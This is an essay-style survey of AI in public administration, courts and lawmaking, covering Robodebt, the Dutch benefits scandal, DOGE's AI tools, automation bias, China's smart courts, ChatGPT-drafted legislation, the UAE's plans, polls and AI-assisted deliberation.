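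More than 20,000 parents had also claimed for additional damage by June 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament. The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. The minister disputes a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 people received compensation wrongly, arguing that postal records show only that the authorities sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Checking would mean assessing every parent again, which the minister refuses to do.

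### How much was the machine's fault?

In Australia, the central error was in the policy. During the 2015 trials, staff handled the cases by hand and still raised debts from the tax data when people did not respond. Automation made it possible to repeat this error 20,000 times a week, and the expected savings depended on removing the staff who might have telephoned an employer and noticed it.

The Dutch model had a more independent role because it helped choose who would suffer. Even so, Amnesty calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Under a gentler recovery law, a high score would have led only to an irritating request for documents. Officials applying the existing law without the model would still have ruined families over paperwork, though perhaps fewer foreign ones. Officials also chose to include citizenship as a factor in the model and to withhold explanations.

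Making either program more accurate would therefore have left much of the problem unsolved. A better Dutch model, for example, might have found more parents who had missed a signature.

### DOGE's AI tools

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in January 2025. It used AI to choose what the US government should stop doing.

Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025), in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, examined the code for an AI tool written by software engineer Sahil Lavingia. The tool was meant to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel because they did not directly support patient care, and it labelled more than 2,000 "munchable". It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and had no reliable information about which work the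 department could do itself. It also produced false contract values, listing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands.

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The department replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that nobody should simply run the code and follow its recommendations. The investigation documented serious faults but did not establish an overall error rate, and some of the cancellations may have been sensible.

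A second tool looked for federal regulations to repeal. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (Natanson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) described a presentation that proposed using it on about 200,000 rules and eliminating half. The housing department had already used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said it had made several errors, sometimes labeling a correct rule as a misreading of the law. The White House said at the time that it had not approved any single plan.

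When DOGE set out to cancel grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025, a staff member gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to court filings. Scholarly societies and authors sued, and in May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the mass cancellation was unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to carry it out. The ruling did not depend on ChatGPT's accuracy, because the government had no right to apply that standard even if every grant was classified correctly.

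### Lawyers on automated decisions

American lawyers discuss such cases in terms of due process, which is the right to notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal when the state decides against someone. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process a person deserves by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

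In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron (2008) argues that the cost of examining software should be weighed against the losses of everyone it affects, not just one claimant. Paying an expert $10,000 to examine a program is hard to justify over one claimant's $2,000 loss, but worthwhile if the same bug affects 10,000 claimants. She also argues that programmers make policy without the public consultation that new rules normally require. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Among other remedies, she recommends publishing the code, testing it regularly, and recording which rules produced each decision.

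In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that government agencies' use of machine learning can fit within existing American law as long as people set its goals and supervise it. They say an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by explaining a program's purpose, data and test performance, even if nobody can trace how it reached a particular result. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that the fair comparison is with human officials, including their faults.

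That comparison is reasonable, but it depends on the agency making it. Australia's department launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its own trials. A person who wants to know why the state thinks they owe A$5,720 also learns little from general performance figures. Danaher's complaint about opacity is strongest in such cases.

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to insist on a human official, because a human may be less accurate and no easier to question. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. Both welfare programs would have violated this right. But most claimants could not tell whether a program was well calibrated, so someone with access to the whole system would have to enforce the right.

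### Notice, reasons and appeal

Robodebt failed on notice, reasons and appeal. Notices went to old addresses and abandoned online accounts, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The debt notices did not explain the sum well enough for someone to reconstruct it. People could appeal, and some succeeded, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's success did not help the next. The appeals system treated a fault in the program as a series of separate mistakes, which illustrates Citron's argument about scale.

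Dutch parents usually learned that they had lost their benefits, but not why. They could go to court, but until 2019 this was of limited use because judges applied the same harsh reading of the law as the tax authorities.

Different rules apply to DOGE's tools for reviewing contracts and regulations. The American government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, so a supplier has less protection than a welfare recipient, and patients who depend on the contract have even less. To repeal a regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review, whether a person or an AI tool drafted the repeal. In April 2025, however, Trump told agencies to skip the comment stage where they could when repealing rules they considered unlawful. The housing department's employee said the tool made mistakes in judging whether rules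 were unlawful.

The Royal Commission recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations and published algorithms. The Australian government was still only starting to develop one in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The article also reports that a check of 23 agencies with legal permission to automate decisions found only four that disclosed doing so.

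### Why human sign-off often fails

The usual safeguard for automated decisions is human sign-off. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Reviewers tend to defer to the algorithm, which is called automation bias, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green also warns that the promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and lets its designers shift blame to the human reviewer.

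The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whatever its source. This pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment, but that experiment took place shortly after the childcare scandal, when they had good reason to be careful.

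So whether officials defer to a computer depends on whether they have the information, time and power to disagree with it. Dutch officials could not see the reasons for a risk score. Australian assessors who use a newer program to set aged care funding could not override it, even when it put a person whose health had declined in a lower category. The department received 834 requests for internal review in the program's first months. Australia's Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but as of July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

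Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that experiments support the proposed oversight. The agency would then need public approval. Albania could test its procurement commission this way by inserting a few wrong scores and counting how many the members catch.

### China's smart courts

Chinese courts have automated much of the work around a judgment. Their "smart court" software transcribes hearings, sorts evidence, finds similar cases and drafts documents. Some systems compare a judge's draft with past decisions and issue a warning if the proposed result is unusual. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a large language model that covers 85 steps, from filing a case to drafting the judgment.

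In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, ruled that AI may assist judges but may never replace them, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, and judges may stop using it at any time and remain responsible for the decision. These rules formally limit AI to advice and drafting.

In practice, judges may feel strong pressure to agree with the AI system. A few months before the ruling, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (2022) that judges who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. This gives a judge with a heavy caseload a good reason to agree. The system's warnings can catch corrupt or careless judgments, which is one of their purposes, but they can also discourage a judge from recognising that a case is unusual.

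### Experiments comparing AI with judges

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Of these two factors, only precedent should have affected the judges' decisions under the law.

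In a study by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant. Sympathy affected the human judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. The researchers could not get GPT-4o to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model, using an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. The result is impressive, and AI has improved since. But the researchers supplied the facts and chose questions that had a correct answer, while trial judges spend much of their time working out whom to believe. Some of the judges may also have departed from the law deliberately to try to reach a fair outcome.

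In the Dutch benefits scandal, the country's highest administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law in 2019, although parliament had not changed the statute. A machine that strictly followed precedent might have kept applying the old reading indefinitely. Human judges had also applied it for years, so the reversal is only a modest point in their favour.

Accurate decisions may also fail to convince the people being judged. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked members of the public to rate imaginary legal proceedings, and found that they considered human judges fairer than AI ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an understandable decision. In some comparisons, an AI that did both seemed about as fair as a human who did neither.

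## AI in lawmaking and political representation

Legislators make the rules that judges and benefits officials apply, and a few legislators have begun to let AI write the text.

### A city law written by ChatGPT

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT in one sentence for a municipal law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The request, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives in English, specified that the law should come from the legislature and not the executive. ChatGPT produced eight articles and a justification in about 15 seconds.

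The bill that went to the council, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), requires the department to pay for the new meter and install it within 30 days of hearing about the theft. If the department misses the deadline, it cannot charge for water used during the period without a meter. Owners still pay if the department proves that they failed to take adequate security measures.

Rosário had not asked for the deadline or the free water. *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, says Rosário had no idea where ChatGPT got the 30-day limit. The councillor had asked the water department for help with the bill but never received a reply.

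Associated Press' *Brazilian city enacts law that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Rosário presented the text unchanged. The council's staff did change it, as shown by a side-by-side comparison on the website of the Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, the city council. The drafting office noticed that ChatGPT's justification broke off in mid-sentence, and Rosário's team asked the chatbot for a complete one. The office also incorporated the eight articles into an existing water law and deleted one that let the department issue supplementary rules. Neither version defines "adequate" security measures, so owners and the department may disagree about what the term requires.

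All 36 councillors voted for the bill in October, and it took effect on November 23. About a week later, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it, telling the Associated Press that the council would never have voted on it had he said so earlier. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called it a "dangerous precedent" and worried about more complex laws, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Another councillor wanted the law revoked. Rosário replied that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same.

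Using ChatGPT to draft the law was defensible, because lobbyists and staff write many laws, and the councillors could read every clause before voting and remain answerable for the result. That doesn't justify keeping its use quiet. A councillor who knew where the 30-day deadline came from might have asked whether the department could meet it. Earlier in 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, had shown that disclosure was easy by mentioning ChatGPT's help in the title of a bill to regulate AI.

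### The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI and the law

The United Arab Emirates wants AI to help maintain its entire body of law. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system and a new office to run it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. One database would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would use it to track how laws affect people and the economy each day, follow legal changes abroad, find gaps and contradictions, and regularly suggest amendments. The government promised to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

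Marginal Revolution's *It's happening, UAE edition* (2025) quotes a Financial Times article in which AI researchers said the UAE's plan to use AI in lawmaking went further than anything elsewhere, but that details were scant. DOGE had a similar tool for finding regulations to repeal, but the UAE also wants AI to suggest new rules.

The UAE Government (2026) gave more details in January 2026, when it launched a white paper written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The paper proposes a live digital replica of the legal system that would simulate an amendment's effects on the economy and society. Humans would make the decision at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

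The government was still developing the system on November 20, 2026, nineteen months after the announcement. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that Al Hammadi hopes to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists next year, with specialists reviewing its drafts. The 70 per cent is therefore still a target that nobody can yet measure. Speed also may not be what the country's lawmaking most needs. Al Hammadi said in January that the government had already updated 90 per cent of federal legislation, which it did without the new system. The white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* (2026).

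According to The Jerusalem Post, Oxford researcher Vincent Straub warned that AI can invent information. Models have improved since then, but tracking a law's effects is difficult even with perfect data. If rents fall after a new housing law, the cause may be the law, a building boom or people leaving the city. Economists spend years on such questions. A system that continuously suggests amendments would have to answer them quickly, and a wrong answer could look as authoritative as a right one.

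An AI system now advises the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 the government announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). On September 2, 2026, the cabinet approved the launch and use of an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and laws, make recommendations and follow up on decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). Two weeks later, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with its own AI platform (The National, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic*, 2026). The announcements contain no examples of the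 cabinet adviser's recommendations, so outsiders cannot judge how often ministers follow them.

Although the UAE's AI system is called a "member", its role involves the lowest degree of delegation. The planned lawmaking system would also draft laws. The UAE's promise of human control means less than the same promise would in Porto Alegre, because voters do not choose the UAE's ministers and its Federal National Council can debate bills but cannot block them. This problem of legitimacy predates AI, but faster lawmaking would leave people outside the government even less time to object.

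### Kristersson and Kyle consult chatbots

In August 2025 Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that chatbots reflect the views of the people who build them, and that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Others worried about state secrets. Kristersson's spokesman said the prime minister put no sensitive information into the chatbots and used them only for rough guidance.

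A few months earlier, New Scientist had used a freedom-of-information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "quantum" and "antimatter" meant, and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. Critics disliked the idea of a minister taking policy advice from a chatbot. Kyle's department replied that ChatGPT did not replace officials' advice.

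Nobody voted for Kristersson's human advisers either, so Dignum's slogan that nobody voted for the AI does little to show that he shouldn't consult it. Her point about who builds the AI is stronger. When Kyle asked why small businesses were not using more AI, he was putting the question to an AI company's product. That would matter less if ministers routinely published such exchanges, but Kyle's department released his because New Scientist forced it to.

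### What people tell pollsters

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, which the pollster carried out with the Heartland Institute between October 31 and November 2, 2025. Forty-one per cent said they would take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions, 49 per cent said they would not, and 10 per cent were unsure. Support was 46 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women.

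Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full question. It began by reminding people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, then asked them to suppose that AI "continues to improve". It left out who would control the AI and whether voters could take the power back. The wording probably raised support, although the blunt phrase about taking power away may have put some people off. Rasmussen could have measured the introduction's effect by leaving it out for half the sample.

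The Heartland Institute is a free-market think tank that opposes socialism and big government. One of its directors, Donald Kendal, called the results "stunning" and saw an "AI strong man mentality" in them. Heartland was therefore not trying to promote government by AI, but it did have an incentive to find an alarming number.

Another result from the same survey is a reason for caution. Forty per cent of voters aged 18 to 24 said they would let AI control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,397 randomly selected American adults in March 2026. Only 24 per cent of Generation Z, the youngest adults polled, supported the military using AI to select targets, and 69 per cent opposed it. The questions differ, but it is hard to see why many people would let AI control the largest militaries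 but object to it selecting targets.

Quinnipiac also found that 80 per cent of adults would refuse a job with an AI supervisor, and that only 21 per cent trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time. It did not ask about AI running the government, so it has no figure for all adults that is comparable to the 41 per cent.

European results also depend heavily on the question. Spain's IE University surveyed 2,500 adults in seven countries in January 2019, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes this first as AI making the decisions and later as AI guiding them, which are different degrees of delegation. In 2021 the university asked people in 11 European countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Overall, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached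 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent in Britain were against. The second question left most seats to humans, so the two surveys do not show that support doubled in two years.

### How AI candidates have done

Far fewer people have voted for AI when they had the chance.

| Election | Candidate | Votes | Who would have held the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama City, Tokyo, April 2018 | "AI mayor" | 4,013 (about 9%) | Michihito Matsuda |
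| UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | AI Steve | 179 (0.3%) | Steve Endacott |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | VIC | 327 (about 3%) | Victor Miller |

Each candidate was legally a human being. Matsuda campaigned with posters of a robot, promising that AI would analyse the city's data and set its policies. Endacott, a businessman whose company built AI Steve, said that voters would suggest policies to the chatbot, a panel of local people would approve or reject them, and he would vote in Parliament as instructed. Miller promised to let VIC, a customised version of ChatGPT, make all the decisions. Nothing would have legally obliged any of them to follow the software. Diella's position is similar, since Albania's decrees make the prime minister responsible for it.

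Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, did not collect the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to stand in the 2022 election. In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth announced in September 2025 that AI would be its leader, after its candidates won no seats that year. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became its formal head.

These results are limited evidence against the polls, because the candidates were little-known outsiders and many people will not waste a vote on someone who cannot win. The candidates also offered a chatbot available at the time, while Heartland's question was about an imaginary system that had kept improving. Still, people who tell a pollster that AI should run the country may mainly mean that politicians are running it badly.

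Another Japanese party has done much better by keeping humans in charge. Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, uses AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions, but its politicians decide what to do with them. It won about 1.5 million votes and one seat in the upper house that July, then 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

### Hidalgo's digital twins

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective behaviour, proposed an "augmented democracy" in which software would replace representatives. Each citizen would have their own *digital twin*, an AI model that predicts how that citizen would vote on a proposal.

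A citizen would train the twin by answering questions and, if willing, by sharing other data such as reading habits or social media posts. The citizen would choose among algorithms from competing developers. When a bill came up, the twin would compare it with what it had learned and predict how the citizen would vote. The citizen could check the prediction and change it, or let it stand. A computer would then add up the votes of all the twins. Hidalgo argues that people don't have time to read every bill and have little reason to trust one politician to represent thousands of them on every subject.

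Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested the prediction step in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). Their data came from an online platform where Brazilians had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of these choices and asked the models to predict the rest. The models were right 69 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also more accurate than assuming that people always prefer the policies of the candidate closest to their own politics.

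If a twin is right 75 per cent of the time and a parliament votes 200 times a year, the twin would cast about 50 votes a year against its owner's wishes. Its chance of getting ten votes in a row right would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

The total can be much more accurate than the individual votes. If a share *p* of citizens supports a bill and every twin has accuracy *a*, the share of twins voting for it will be about

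*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

With 60 per cent support and 75 per cent accuracy, this gives 0.45 + 0.10, or 55 per cent. The margin shrinks, but the side with majority support still wins, because in a large population the random errors largely cancel out.

The twins' errors do not cancel out if the twins predict some people's views better than others'. An early version of the Brazilian study found that the models predicted liberal and college-educated participants more accurately. If the twins were right about 76 per cent of a bill's supporters but only 69 per cent of its opponents, a bill that 46 per cent of citizens support and 54 per cent oppose would receive 0.46 × 0.76 + 0.54 × 0.31, or just under 52 per cent of the vote. It would pass against the wishes of the majority, and the result would look like an ordinary close vote.

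Newer models may well do better, but people's own answers are also inconsistent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Even a perfect prediction of a person's vote is not their consent. A wife who knows exactly how her husband will vote still cannot cast his ballot. Voting is something a person does, and they can change their mind until they do it, perhaps after hearing an argument or reading the bill. If digital twins trained on last year's opinions voted for citizens, they could keep voting for views those citizens no longer hold.

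Hidalgo's supporters can reply that people already consent to politicians they barely know voting for them, usually without knowing what the next vote will be about, so they should also be able to authorise a program they trained themselves. This reply is good as long as people check their twins. But the proposal exists because people lack the time to follow every bill, so most would probably leave the twin alone, and automation bias would make them less likely to correct it when they did look. A politician also has to defend a vote in public and can lose an election over it, whereas nobody would have to explain why millions of twins passed a bad law.

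### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also help groups of people work out what they think, without voting on their behalf. The best-known experiment is in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. They recruited 5,734 people in Britain across several studies, mostly working in groups of about five.

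1. Each person wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model wrote several possible statements of the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best one.
4. The members read the leading statement and wrote criticisms of it.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members chose the one they preferred.

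Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer and fairer. The groups were also less divided after the discussion. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms without abandoning the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to reflect the British population, produced similar results.

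The 56 per cent is a modest lead, and it was over ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professional mediators. The participants also never talked to each other, so they could not question someone's experience or discover that they had misunderstood another participant, which is much of the point of a citizens' assembly. The system did not check facts either, so a group could agree on a false statement.

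Public trials have used AI more cautiously. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's ideas more than a million times. Tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, then sorted and summarised the results. No human team could have read all of that material so quickly, but local officials still had to decide what to do with the results. The participants were volunteers, so wide agreement among them does not prove wide agreement in the county.

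In a 2025 survey experiment in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. People with favourable views of AI were less put off, so an AI-run assembly might attract an unrepresentative group. Tessler and colleagues address wide and equal participation in a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They argue that AI could let many more people deliberate at once, but accept that this is far from certain to work.

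The Habermas Machine leaves more of the decision with people than Hidalgo's twins would. Its participants write the opinions, criticise the draft and choose the final text. But the software uses predicted votes to choose which statement they read first, and people can only criticise a statement they have seen. An operator who adjusted how it chooses could steer a group without changing anyone's vote. Showing participants the rejected statements, and letting them bring one back, would make such steering harder.
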